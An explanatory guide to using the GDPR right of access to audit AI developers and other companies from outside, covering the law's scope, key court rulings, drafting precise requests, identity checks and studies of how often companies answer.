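# Using the legal right of access to personal data to audit AI systems from outside

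## The right of access and how outsiders can use it to audit

The right of access is a person's legal right to learn whether an organisation processes personal data about them, to get a copy of that data, and to find out how the organisation uses it. In the European Union, the right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The right belongs to individuals, but researchers, journalists and campaigners also use it to examine companies from outside, often by combining the responses many people receive. Companies that develop AI systems also hold personal data and have the same duty to respond.

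Suppose a woman in Dublin has used a company's chatbot for a year. She emails the company to ask for a copy of all the personal data it holds on her, along with the other information the law entitles her to. Her email is an access request, which requires no lawyer or special form. Privacy International, a campaign group that has sent many such requests, says in its guide *7+1 tips on how to make the most out of your DSAR* (2020; "DSAR" stands for "data subject access request") that even a spoken request or a comment on the company's social media page is enough. The group still advises making the request in writing so that there is a record.

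When a person makes an access request, the company must confirm whether it processes data about her and, if it does, send her a copy. It must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it will keep it, and where it got any data she did not supply. If it makes certain important decisions about her by automated means, it must give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

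A company has one month from receiving a request to answer it. Article 12 of the GDPR, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its near-identical UK version, allows two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes them necessary. A company that decides not to act must explain why within the first month and tell the requester that they can go to court or complain to a data protection authority, the public body that enforces the law. The official UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal name, makes the answer free unless the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

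### What counts as personal data, and who must answer

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. *Researching with Data Rights* (Ausloos and Veale, 2020) notes that this generally covers opinions about a person, even if they are wrong or were generated by a computer. "Processing" is defined just as broadly and includes mere storage. So the woman in Dublin can ask for her conversations, and also for an age estimate or a warning flag that the company's software attached to her account. She cannot insist on whole documents, because the courts have held that the right covers only the personal data inside them. This excludes most internal memos and design papers.

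The controller must answer an access request. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Data Subject Access Requests*, defines controllers as "those who decide how and why data are processed". A firm that only handles data on a controller's behalf is a processor, and may not answer a request sent to it. An auditor of an AI product can therefore send a request to the wrong firm. If a bank runs its customer chat on a model rented from an AI developer, the bank will usually be the controller for those conversations, even if the auditor is more interested in the developer.

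These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

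### Access and portability

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a related right to data portability, which lets them take their data from one service to another. Both rights produce a copy of personal data, and people often confuse them. Auditors should distinguish them because portability covers much less. The table sets out the differences, most of which Ausloos and Veale describe.

| | Access (Article 15) | Portability (Article 20) |
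|---|---|---|
| Which data | All personal data the controller processes | Data the person provided, which regulators read to include data observed from use of the service, but not inferences |
| Legal ground for the processing | Any | Only consent or a contract with the person |
| Paper files | Included if part of a filing system | Excluded |
| Explanations | Purposes, sources, recipients and so on | None |
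| Format | A commonly used electronic form, if the request was electronic | Structured, commonly used and machine-readable |

The second row matters because companies often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows them to use data without asking first, though people can object. The right to portability doesn't cover data held only on that ground.

Access is the better right for most audits, because they often examine what a company has inferred about its users. Its drawback is that a company can answer an Article 15 request with a file that a human can read but a program cannot easily parse. For *How to Drill Into Silos*, Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas (2024) built a public set of sample answers for other researchers to work on. They used Article 15 requests and chose machine-readable options wherever a company offered them.

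### Answers by download tool

Most large companies now answer access requests through a page in the account settings instead of writing individual replies. The user presses a button and later collects a data download package, which is one or more files that software has compiled. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) listed Google, Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, Uber, Apple, Netflix and Microsoft among the companies with such tools.

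The tools make requests quick to send and produce answers similar enough to compare across many requests. However, Leschke and colleagues note that a package can take up to 30 days to arrive, though it usually comes much faster, and that some companies then leave it online for only a few days. Anyone who misses that window has to request the package again. Some forms do not let the user choose between access and portability, so it may be unclear which right the package is meant to satisfy.

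A company's download tool may not provide everything the right of access covers, because the company decided in advance what the tool would export, based on its own view of what it must provide. When Boeschoten and colleagues wrote, Facebook's packages left out information about a user's friends, apart from their interactions with the user, and gave no details of the company's proprietary algorithms. Some of these omissions may be lawful, because the right of access must not harm the rights of other people or expose trade secrets. But an auditor who wants to know where data came from or who received it will often have to send a written request for whatever the download leaves out.

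### From one person's record to a research method

The answer to a single access request lets an outsider check only one record, but even that can be very useful. In 2011 Max Schrems, then a law student in Austria, sent Facebook an access request and received more than 1,200 pages. He complained to the Irish data protection authority, and his case eventually ended Safe Harbour, the agreement under which companies moved personal data from the EU to the United States. One record can also disprove a general claim. If a chatbot company says it erases deleted conversations within 30 days, but its answer to an access request includes a conversation deleted a year earlier, the claim is not always true.

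It does not show how often the statement fails, or for whom. Finding that out requires answers from many people. The German campaign OpenSCHUFA, for example, tried to reverse-engineer the country's main credit-scoring system, and more than 4,000 people gave it the records they had obtained from the scoring company, SCHUFA. No single record could have shown how the formula treated different groups, and the pooled records could not settle the matter either, because the volunteers were disproportionately white men.

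How many answers to access requests an audit needs depends on how much the thing under study varies from person to person. As a rough guide, Ausloos and Veale say that a few people are enough to study a tracking system that works the same way on everyone, but not a credit score, which depends heavily on who the person is. Leschke and colleagues add that researchers can compare many users of one company or follow one user across several companies.

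The idea of treating all this as a research method took shape around 2019, when Ausloos circulated a working paper, *GDPR Transparency as a research method* (2019). *Researching with Data Rights* developed the argument in full. Researchers had been losing access to the data of large online platforms, and Ausloos and Veale found fault with each of the usual ways of getting it:

- Companies can share data by agreement, but they then choose the researchers and may want to approve the findings.
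- Programming interfaces serve software developers first. Twitter's public ones delivered at most 1% of public tweets, and a company can alter or close an interface whenever it likes.
- Scraping web pages, or intercepting the traffic from a phone, needs no permission, but it is laborious and breaks when the company changes its code.
- Disclosure laws mostly cover public bodies.

Ausloos and Veale call access requests "adversarial", because they do not depend on the company's goodwill, and "bottom-up", because the data comes through the company's users. Requests can also obtain data that scraping and interception miss, such as the records about people that online advertising companies pass directly between servers, which cannot be seen by watching a browser. Ausloos and Veale caution that this depends heavily on the firms answering truthfully and fully.

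The article also offers a planning sequence. Researchers decide on the aim, the data they need, the legal provision that will get it, the sample, how to recruit participants, how to deal with participants and companies, and how to analyse the data. The sequence is deliberately vague because it is meant for many disciplines. Its order is sensible, though, since researchers settle their question before they request data.

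Some research of this kind studies the people who supply their data. Boeschoten and colleagues wanted to use data download packages for social science, and in their worked example, they use Instagram files to study whether Dutch teenagers feel different emotions at home than elsewhere. An audit instead treats the files as evidence about the company, so a gap in a file may itself be a finding.

*Data subject rights as a research methodology* (Habu and Henderson, 2023) is the best early survey of how researchers used these rights. Habu and Henderson searched six databases in November 2021 and kept 32 of the 3,410 results, 29 of which used the right of access. The studies were small, averaging 39 requests each, and only three involved more than a hundred. In the largest, one person sent 230 portability requests to many companies.

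Most of the 32 studies audited how organisations handle requests. Only four used the rights to collect data for other research. Two of these obtained the files that corporations kept on activists, and a third reconstructed drivers' journeys and actions from car makers' data. In the fourth, Zwiebelmann and Henderson (2021) tried to audit "pervasive systems", the connected devices and sensors of everyday life, by comparing the data that companies returned with a known record of what had happened. The audit failed because the returned data was too poor.

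That is a small body of work for such an ambitious method. The true amount is somewhat larger, because Habu and Henderson left out work by journalists and activists and so missed campaigns like OpenSCHUFA. Interest has also widened since. A free book on data access for research from the Institute of Network Cultures (2026) opens with a chapter by Ausloos and Siddharth Peter de Souza, and has others on herders in Ghana and on teaching data literacy.

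### How independent such an audit is

Here, an external audit means that people who neither work for an organisation nor need its permission examine its systems or conduct against a standard they can state. The standard might be a legal duty, a promise in the organisation's privacy policy, or a log that the auditors kept themselves.

Access requests make outside audits possible because the company has no say in who does the auditing. It signs no contract with the auditors and cannot vet their findings. On Ausloos and Veale's 2020 reading, it also cannot demand a good motive. English and Dutch courts had by then held that a person may make a request for any purpose, and the EU's top court had not objected to people seeking evidence for a lawsuit. The company cannot lawfully refuse a valid request. It can invoke exceptions, but it must show that a request is unfounded or excessive, and a trade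 secret does not entitle it to withhold everything.

Access requests are a weak audit tool in one respect, because the company compiles the answer. Its staff or software decides which databases to search, what counts as personal data and whether the requester has proved their identity. Habu and Henderson recount how Michael Veale and colleagues asked Apple for recordings made through its voice assistant, Siri. Apple refused, saying that its privacy protections prevented it from complying. In effect, the company argued that it could not match the recordings to a person reliably enough to hand them over, and outsiders had little means of checking this. Worse, some organisations have responded to access requests by deleting the data, which removes the evidence an auditor needs.

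Even an independent auditor who uses access requests relies on the company being audited for evidence. Auditors can reduce this problem by running test accounts and logging everything the accounts do, so that they know what a complete answer should contain. They can also complain to a data protection authority, which has investigative powers that auditors lack. Neither remedy helps much when nobody outside the company suspects that a record exists.

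### Where the right exists

The GDPR protects people whatever their nationality or residence, if the organisation's processing falls under the regulation. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the right in an almost unchanged text, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). California has a right of access under its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, and Canada, Brazil and Japan have their own versions. Boeschoten and colleagues caution that rights outside Europe are often more limited than the GDPR's. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so Americans depend on state law, and some states have no such law.

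In practice, companies also offer their download tools in countries without a right of access. Of the large global companies that Boeschoten and colleagues knew of, only WeChat restricted its tool to the European Union. Users without a right of access can therefore often obtain a package and give it to researchers, but they have no recourse if it is incomplete or never comes. For an audit that may end in a dispute, it is safer to recruit people protected by a strong access law and to register test accounts at addresses in places with such a law. Leschke and colleagues suggest the EU or California.

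## Choosing a question the right can answer

An access request can obtain only what Article 15 of the GDPR lists, so an auditor should check a question against that list before recruiting anyone. Article 15(1) covers information about the processing, and Article 15(3) covers a copy of the data.

The law leaves open how specific a company's answers must be. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addresses much of this question in its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023). The EU's national data protection authorities use the board to agree on a common reading of the law. The guidelines do not bind courts, but those authorities also hear complaints about poor answers. Under the guidelines, a company must above all tailor its answer to the person asking. It may reuse text from its privacy policy only if the text is up to date and accurate for that person.

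### The information in Article 15(1)

For someone who never opened an account with an AI developer, the most interesting part of the company's answer may be whether it processes her data at all.

The company must then give its purposes. According to the EDPB, it has to name the purposes that apply to this requester and, if there are several, explain which data it uses for which, rather than list everything it might do with people's data. That makes "did you train on my conversations?" a proper access question. A service's terms describe what happens to conversations in general, so a user needs a full answer to her request to learn what happened to hers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined six generative AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All the providers except Google explicitly stated that they would train on users' prompts and the system's outputs, and the only control they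 offered was an opt-out. All except DeepSeek explicitly treated prompts and outputs as personal data, which makes it hard for them to argue that conversations fall outside an access request.

The categories of data are labels such as "approximate location" or "safety flags", and the company should leave out any that do not apply to the requester. An auditor learns little from the labels alone but can use them as a checklist for the copy of the data. If the company lists safety flags and the copy contains none, the auditor knows to ask about them.

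The company must state the storage period precisely enough for the requester to know how long it will keep her data, and it should give separate periods for different kinds of data. The EDPB rejects wording such as "deletion after expiry of the statutory storage periods". An auditor can test a precise answer by sending a second request after the period ends.

The company must also tell the requester about her other rights, including the right to complain to an authority. This text is mostly standard, but it can reveal the legal ground for the processing. Article 15 does not require the company to state that ground, though the EDPB recommends it. The right to object exists only where a company relies on legitimate interests or a public task, so a developer that offers a right to object to training has in effect disclosed that it relies on one of those grounds.

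If the data did not come from the requester, the company must give "any available information" about its source. In the EDPB's example, a retailer's privacy policy lists three credit agencies that it may consult. When the retailer answers an access request, it must name the one it did consult. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies the rule to AI training in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024). It expects a developer that scrapes the web to keep the addresses of the pages it collected, so that it can give them to people who ask. A developer that has merged several datasets and cannot trace a person's data to one of them should name them all. An auditor could learn a great deal from such answers, but the rule covers only "available" information, so a developer that kept poor records has less to disclose.

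Article 15(1)(h), which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in case C-203/22, covers the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 15(2) covers the safeguards for any data the company sends outside the EU, so a user could learn from the company's answer that her chats leave the EU.

### Named recipients

Article 15(1)(c) refers to "the recipients or categories of recipient" of the data, and for years companies could argue that this let them choose which to disclose. In January 2019 a man identified in court papers as RW asked Österreichische Post, Austria's postal company, who had received his data. It replied that it offered personal data to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website. After he sued, it listed types of customer, including mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties, but named none. Two Austrian courts found that sufficient.

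In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (C-154/21, 2023), the CJEU held that people requesting access to their data can choose whether to be told the names of its recipients or only the categories of recipient. The court found the GDPR's wording ambiguous and looked to the purpose of the right of access. People need to know who holds their data to have it corrected or erased, or to sue. A company asked for names may give only categories if it cannot identify the recipients, for instance because it has not chosen them yet, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

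The names of recipients may be the most productive item on the list for an auditor of an AI system. The names could include the contractors who rate conversations, the cloud firms that store them and the partners that license them. But the CNIL accepts that a developer may be unable to name the people who downloaded a dataset it made public. The GDPR also does not count a public authority as a recipient when it obtains data for a particular inquiry under national or EU law, so the answer may leave out police requests.

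### What counts as a copy

The leading case on copies also began in Austria. In December 2018 a man asked CRIF, a firm that reports on people's creditworthiness, for the emails and database extracts that contained his data. CRIF sent him a summary list, and the Austrian data protection authority saw nothing wrong with that.

In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-487/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a copy is a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the requester's personal data. A general description or a list of categories does not qualify. The data includes what the company has worked out about the requester, such as an assessment of their ability to pay.

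Requesters cannot generally insist on whole documents, but the judgment also requires the company to supply extracts, or even entire documents, if the requester cannot exercise her rights effectively without them. The CJEU said that context is essential when a company generated the data from other data, and when an empty field is itself informative.

Both are common in AI systems. Suppose a chatbot user's file contains the entry "risk: 0.82". She can argue that the number is unintelligible without its scale and the messages that produced it. If the field for the date she opted out of training is empty, the company may never have recorded her choice.

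The right to metadata, such as the time of a message or the version of the model that answered it, is less certain. The CJEU found no separate right to it in Article 15(3), so the requester would have to show that it relates to her or that she needs it to understand the rest of the data. But the CNIL recommends that developers supply the annotations and metadata attached to a person's training data.

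### What a company can lawfully leave out

Article 15(4) protects the rights and freedoms of others, and the EDPB counts the company itself among the "others". Trade secrets can therefore justify omitting data, but a commercial interest in secrecy alone cannot. The company has to show that disclosure would harm someone's rights in the particular case. It must then look for a way to disclose the data without that harm, such as blacking out a name, and may decide whose rights prevail only if there is none.

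One of the EDPB's examples is close to an AI audit. A gaming platform bans a player for cheating, and he asks for his data and the reasons for the ban. The platform should give him the log entries, dates and software detections that led to it. It doesn't have to reveal how its anti-cheat software works if that is a trade secret, partly because knowing this would help him evade the software. Similarly, a user whose chatbot account is suspended could expect to get the messages that triggered the suspension, but not the rules of the filter that flagged them.

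The EDPB reads Article 15(4) as limiting only access to the data, not the information in Article 15(1). An auditor who expects a company to invoke trade secrets therefore has a stronger legal case for requesting sources and recipients than for requesting internal scores.

Article 11 covers data that a company cannot link to the requester. A company that does not need to know whom its data concerns does not have to keep names or account numbers just to answer access requests. It may decline a request if it shows that it cannot identify the requester in its data, unless she supplies details that make the search possible. For example, someone who wants security camera footage can give the day and time. Developers usually do not need to identify the people in a training dataset, so the CNIL suggests that people looking for themselves in one could offer a username or a photograph.

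A company can usually link conversations stored under an account to the user, because it recognises the user by their login. It may be unable to link copies of the same conversations in a training dataset if the developer removed the account number. Participants should therefore note usernames, dates and a few distinctive phrases before they send anything.

The largest limit is that the right covers only personal data. It does not cover a developer's business plans, statistics about its users as a whole or, in most cases, its security measures. In an example from the EDPB, a person may be entitled to an IT department's reports of incidents she triggered, but not to the company's general database of IT problems. By the same logic, a user can ask which of her messages a safety filter flagged, but not how often the filter is wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether the trained model itself contains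 personal data, and *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it unclear how a developer could answer a request about the model.

The company has to supply the data it holds when the request arrives, including data that is wrong or that it should have deleted. The EDPB extends this to data that remains only in back-ups, if the company can technically retrieve it. A request is therefore a good way to check whether a company keeps its deletion promises, but it is much less useful for investigating an event from two years ago if the company properly deleted the logs after six months.

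### Sorting the questions

Some questions can only be answered with personal data from more than one person. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used access requests to study how Uber pays its drivers. One driver's file could show how Uber had split the fares on that driver's trips, but the researchers had to compare many drivers' files to learn whether Uber's new pricing system had made pay more unequal between them. They used the files of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips, and found that inequality had grown.

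The table sorts some questions an auditor might ask. "One request" means that a full and honest answer to one person would settle the question for that person.

| Question | What it takes | Where the answer would come from, or why there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on my conversations? | One request | The purposes, matched to particular conversations. Article 11 may get in the way if the developer removed my account details. |
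| From whom did the company obtain my data? | One request | The sources, as far as the company's records go |
| Who has received my conversations? | One request | The recipients, by name |
| What age does the system think I am? | One request | The copy, which includes inferences |
| Does the company still hold a chat I deleted? | One request | The copy |
| Does the system treat groups differently? | Pooled requests | Copies that record the system's decisions, combined with what participants say about themselves |
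| How often does the system mistake adults for children? | Pooled requests | The age estimates in many copies, compared with participants' real ages |
| Did a new algorithm lower workers' pay? | Pooled requests | Job records from before and after the change |
| What did the developer's safety tests find? | Not answerable | The results describe the model and not the requester |
| What share of the training data came from news sites? | Not answerable | This is a statistic about the dataset |
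| Could a thief steal the model? | Not answerable | Security measures are not, in general, personal data |

The question about groups is the least reliably answerable of those in the middle of the table. Access requests can answer it for a system that records a decision about each person, such as a credit score or an account suspension. It is much harder to answer for a chatbot's advice, because people ask different things and the file contains no ready measure of how well the system treated them.

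An auditor can sometimes make a question at the bottom of the table answerable by narrowing it. Users can't use the right of access to get the developer's safety test results, but a user can request the scores that the developer's safety filter gave her messages, and a few hundred users could pool theirs. The pooled scores would show how the filter handled those users' messages in practice, but not what the developer knew before release.

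### From a vague question to a precise request

Suppose the chatbot user in Dublin wants to know whether the company respects its users' choices about their data. No company can answer that usefully, because "respects" is a judgement, "users" includes people other than her, and she has not said which choice she means.

Suppose a user switched off the setting that lets a company train on her conversations on 1 March. She can ask whether the company has used any conversation she had after that date to train a model. This question fits Article 15(1)(a) of the GDPR because it concerns her own data and the purpose of its use. She should also ask about testing and "service improvement", because the company might not count these as training.

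General questions are easy to answer with general text, which some companies send whatever the law requires. In *Needle in the Haystack*, Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023) tested access requests on 27 online services. Zoom replied with general information about privacy, and Wikipedia pointed them to the user settings page. The wordings on the left below make that kind of reply more likely.

| Invites a generic reply | Harder to answer generically |
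|---|---|
| How do you use my data? | For which purposes have you used the conversations in my account, and which conversations did you use for each? |
| Do you share data with third parties? | Which companies have received my conversations? Please name each one. |
| Where does your training data come from? | From which web pages, datasets or companies did you get the data about me that I did not give you? |
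| Is your system biased against people like me? | Which scores, labels or decisions about me has your system produced? |

Precise wording has a risk of its own. The EDPB treats a broad request as a request for everything, but it lets a company confine its reply to particular points if that is clearly all the person wants. She should therefore ask for everything first and add her questions afterwards. Privacy International suggests listing all the questions that Article 15 allows when a person seriously doubts that the processing is lawful. Her request might read:

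> I use your chatbot under the account linked to this email address. Please send me a copy of all the personal data you hold about me, and all the information that Article 15(1) and (2) of the GDPR entitles me to. On 1 March I switched off the setting that lets you train on my conversations. As part of your full answer, please tell me:
>
> 1. which of my conversations since 1 March you have used to train, test or improve any model or service, and for which of these purposes;
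> 2. the name of every recipient of those conversations, including contractors;
> 3. how long you will keep those conversations, including any copies in training datasets;
> 4. any labels, ratings or scores that people or software have attached to those conversations.
>
> If the answer to any of these is "none", please say so. A link to your privacy policy would not answer these questions.

The date and the account help the company find the right records, which makes it harder for the company to rely on Article 11. Asking for an explicit "none" matters because silence could mean either that the company has nothing or that it did not look.

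Before sending the request, she should write down what each possible reply would prove. If the company lists a conversation from April under training, it has contradicted its own setting. If it answers "none", she has a definite statement that later evidence could disprove, though she cannot check it herself. If it sends only general text, she has learned nothing about her conversations. RW also got a general reply, but because he had specifically asked for the recipients' identities, he could show the courts exactly what was missing.

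## Sending requests and measuring who answers

The woman in Dublin now has a precise request and must get it to people who will act on it. An auditor with a hundred participants must send a hundred requests in the same way and keep a record of each, because a company's silence proves little if nobody can show that the request arrived.

### Finding the right channel

A company's privacy policy should name the controller and give a contact for requests, so requesters can start there. Completing a request can be tedious. Pöhn and colleagues needed 5.7 steps on average across the 27 services they studied, and they ran into broken links and outdated instructions. Some apps lacked a request function that the same company's website had.

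Companies may also turn away a request sent through the wrong channel. For *Lessons in VCR Repair*, Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (2023) sent requests under California's access law to the developers of 109 popular Android apps. Of these developers, 65% offered email and 39% a web form or portal. Sixteen redirected the researchers to a different channel. An auditor who is redirected should use the new channel but keep proof of the first attempt, in case of a later dispute over when the one-month deadline began.

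Automated channels are faster. In Pöhn and colleagues' tests, email requests took an average of 374 hours to be answered, compared with 70 hours for requests through a website, app or chat. Auditors who use a download tool will usually also need to send an email requesting the data it leaves out. Sending both requests on the same day is safer, because some companies limit how often a person can ask. Reddit refused Pöhn and colleagues a second request within a month, even though its first download link had expired early.

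Auditors who rely on test accounts should create spares, because accounts can disappear before anyone sends a request. After a month, the German retailer Otto deactivated the account of a user whom Pöhn and colleagues had invented. For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann asked the vendors of 225 apps for data three times between 2015 and 2019, and 27% of the researchers' user accounts disappeared during that period.

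### Proving identity

A company has to decide whether a requester is who they claim to be. It may send someone's private data to a stranger if it checks too little, but demanding too much proof blocks people who are entitled to an answer. The GDPR leaves most of this to the company's judgement. Article 12(6) lets the company request more information when it has "reasonable doubts" about the requester's identity, but the law does not list which proofs are acceptable.

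Several research teams have tested identity checks by requesting other people's data, with those people's consent. Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, sent requests in Knerr's name to about 150 organisations, using a fake email account and facts about her that anyone could find or guess. The letter asked whether a security breach had exposed her data, to suggest that she might be preparing a lawsuit. Just over half held data on her, and about a quarter of those sent sensitive data without checking who was asking. Pavur and Knerr argue that the GDPR's deadlines and fines help an impostor, because a company may think it riskier to challenge a genuine request than to answer a false one.

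In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019) doctored a scan of an identity card and posed as two of their co-authors. They obtained full access to personal data from 15 of 55 organisations, including financial transactions and location history. All 15 processed requests manually. None of the 14 organisations that required people to log in and use a dedicated page released any data.

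The team warned the 15 organisations and advised each on a fix. Two years later, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues tried again in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (2022). Eight of the 15 again released data to the impostor, and nine others did so for the first time. Unlike the first round, the second used registered letters claiming that emails were bouncing, which may have persuaded staff who would have doubted an email.

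Other companies ask for too much proof of identity. Four developers wanted a signed affidavit from Samarin and colleagues, and at least one wanted it notarised, which California's rules forbid. Five refused because the researchers, who were using invented names, could not produce the documents they demanded. An identity document is also a poor check. In the 2022 study by Di Martino and colleagues, data protection officers confirmed that organisations generally have no tools to detect a doctored scan. A company that has no record of a customer's national identity number cannot tell whether the number on the card is right, and asking for the card gives it data it did not have before.

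The best approach is to have participants send requests while logged in, or from the email address on the account. If a company still asks for a passport, the participant can offer to log in or to supply details of recent use. Samarin and colleagues proposed logging in instead, and two companies accepted. An invented user has no passport, so Pöhn and colleagues used a real person's account wherever they expected a company to ask for proof of identity.

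### Dates, reminders and follow-up questions

The auditor should log the date, channel and exact text of each request, along with any acknowledgement, identity check, notice of extension and reply. The log should also have room for free-form notes. Petelka, Oreglia and colleagues (2022) found in *Generating Practices* that the process was not linear and that participants needed many workarounds, which fixed fields would miss.

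Proof of delivery helps when an organisation denies receiving a request. Four organisations told Di Martino and colleagues in the 2022 study that they had not found or received a registered letter, although tracking showed it had been delivered. One retailer blamed a wrong postal code. When the researchers pointed to the address in its own privacy policy, the retailer deleted the requester's data without consent. The researchers later found that some translations of the policy gave a different code. A dated copy of the policy would help in a dispute over the address.

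A company that hasn't answered in the first few weeks may still do so. Samarin and colleagues waited a median of seven days for an answer, but the slowest took 76. Of the 58 developers they contacted by free-form message, 18 never confirmed receipt. Participants who make a request inside an app should also keep checking the app, since about a quarter of the in-app requests in Pöhn and colleagues' study produced no email when the download was ready.

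Reminders change the results considerably. In *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017), seven people sent 106 requests, mostly to Dutch organisations, in the year before the GDPR applied. They sent a reminder after four weeks, the legal deadline at the time, and a second one two weeks later that mentioned the data protection authority. Organisations answered about half of the requests by the deadline and about 80% eventually. Thirty answers came only after a reminder.

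A second letter can also improve the content of the answers. For *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (2016), Herrmann and Lindemann wrote to app vendors and followed up with a more formal request. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 22% to 43%, while the share of vendors who did not reply fell only from 45% to 39%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from vendors whose first reply was unsatisfactory.

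In the study by Mahieu and colleagues, participants adapted 16 of their first requests to ask for particular data, and only three got a direct response. Almost all of the 13 follow-up letters got an individual reply. The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, told one participant that it did not use any of her personal data. She replied that, according to its own website, it processed the work and income history of every employee in the country, and UWV then sent her many pages of records. An auditor should plan for at least one round of follow-up and treat the first reply as provisional.

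### Coding the replies

Before the first reply arrives, the auditor should write down what will count as an answer. Three codes are enough for a headline figure:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| None | The company has sent no reply of substance by the deadline, including any extension it announced. An automatic acknowledgement is not a reply. |
| Incomplete | The reply leaves out something that Article 15 covers, without a lawful reason, or gives general text where the request called for specifics. |
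| Satisfactory | The reply contains a copy of the data and answers each question for this person, or explains credibly why the company has no data. |

Some replies don't fit these codes well. A company that says it cannot verify the requester has replied, but either side may be at fault, so the auditor should record these cases separately. The auditor should also keep a separate count of replies that say "we hold no data about you". Samarin and colleagues received this reply from eight developers, and seven of those replies were inconsistent with logs of the apps' network traffic.

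It also helps to code each part of the reply. Mahieu and colleagues noted whether an organisation had covered the data, its purpose, its source and its recipients, and whether the answer was specific or general. Anyone can later apply a stricter or looser rule without rereading the letters. Two people should code separately and a third should settle disagreements, as Samarin and colleagues did for privacy policies.

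The rule for counting answers can affect the result more than the companies' behaviour does. In its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb analysed 121 access requests connected with its cases since 2018. It rated 20 of the outcomes (16.5%) satisfactory and 65 (53.7%) incomplete, and the other 36 requests (almost 30%) got no answer.

| What counts as a response | Calculation | Response rate |
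|---|---|---|
| Any reply | (20 + 65) ÷ 121 | 70.2% |
| Only a satisfactory reply | 20 ÷ 121 | 16.5% |

Of noyb's requests, 70% got a reply and 83.5% did not get a satisfactory one. Both figures are accurate, so a company lobbyist could cite the first and noyb could headline its findings with the second. Of the 85 replies alone, 20 (23.5%) were satisfactory.

Published studies contain the same ambiguity. The *Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR* covers requests to 38 companies that had tracked its researchers online. Of these, 21 (55%) disclosed information in time but only 13 (34%) sent a copy of the data, and either figure could be reported as the response rate.

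### How often companies answer

The table compares the main studies that sent genuine requests, in order of publication. The last column gives each study's own measure of a good answer.

| Study | Requests | No answer | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Lindemann | Vendors of 150 apps, before the GDPR | 39% after a second request | 43% supplied the data the researchers had seen the app send, or correctly said there was none |
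| Mahieu and colleagues | 106, before the GDPR | 17% | 22% answered every part of the request |
| Kröger and colleagues | Vendors of 225 apps, in three rounds | 19–26% | 53% in 2018 and 41% in 2019 sent the data or credibly said they no longer had it |
| Samarin and colleagues | 109, under California law | 19% | 63% sent data |
| Pöhn and colleagues | 27 services | 22% | 41% sent data in line with Article 15 |
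| noyb | 121 | Almost 30% | 16.5% were satisfactory |

In every study except the oldest, between 17% and about 30% of companies never answered, so an auditor who writes to many companies can expect roughly a fifth to a third not to reply. The share that gave good answers varies much more, largely because the researchers measured different things. Samarin and colleagues counted any developer that sent data. Their figure would have been far lower if they had also required the rest of the information, because only 36% of the developers who sent data named even the categories of companies that received it.

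Kröger and colleagues went back to the same vendors, so their results are better evidence of change over time than the table, which shouldn't be read as a trend. They expected the GDPR to improve matters. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020) reports that acceptable answers instead fell from 53% in 2018, the year the law took effect, to 41% in 2019. Between 7% and 13% of responses contained deceptive or misleading statements.

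Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) reached a much more favourable verdict in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*. They requested data from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp, using two people's long-standing accounts, and compared the exports from 2018 and 2023. They called the process satisfactory for nearly all the services. Microsoft was the clear exception because its request form was hard to find and some login codes never arrived.

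This seems to conflict with noyb's 16.5%, particularly as many of noyb's requests also went to big technology companies. But Pöhn and Gruschka were praising the process, in that users could request a package and get one. They also concluded that no service met every requirement, and that Amazon and Apple had left data out of their 2018 exports. Most of these packages might well have counted as incomplete under noyb's standard.

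The samples differ as well. noyb counted requests related to its own cases, and a campaign group has little reason to bring a case against a company that answers promptly and fully. Its 16.5% is therefore probably lower than the rate for companies in general. noyb included at most two complaints per company, which stops a few notorious firms from dominating the figure but does not make the sample representative. noyb argues that its figure could instead be too high, because people without lawyers or the time to send several reminders would get worse results. That is plausible for any one company, but it does not correct for how noyb chose its companies. noyb also does not explain in its note on method how it distinguished incomplete answers from satisfactory ones.

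Anyone reusing these rates should check them against the original studies. A comparison table in Samarin and colleagues' article lists 19–26% as the share of vendors who responded to Kröger and colleagues, but that is the share who did not respond. The table also includes the impersonation experiments, in which a company may have stayed silent because it spotted the fraud.

Even a reliable average across companies would be of limited use for auditing one AI developer. A hundred participants who write to that developer may all receive the output of the same tool or template. In Mahieu and colleagues' study, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport gave four people the same answer, that it held no personal data on them, even though one had asked about a particular flight and another about Wi-Fi tracking of her phone. The identical letters are good evidence of how the airport handled requests, but they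 are not four independent tests of whether it held data.

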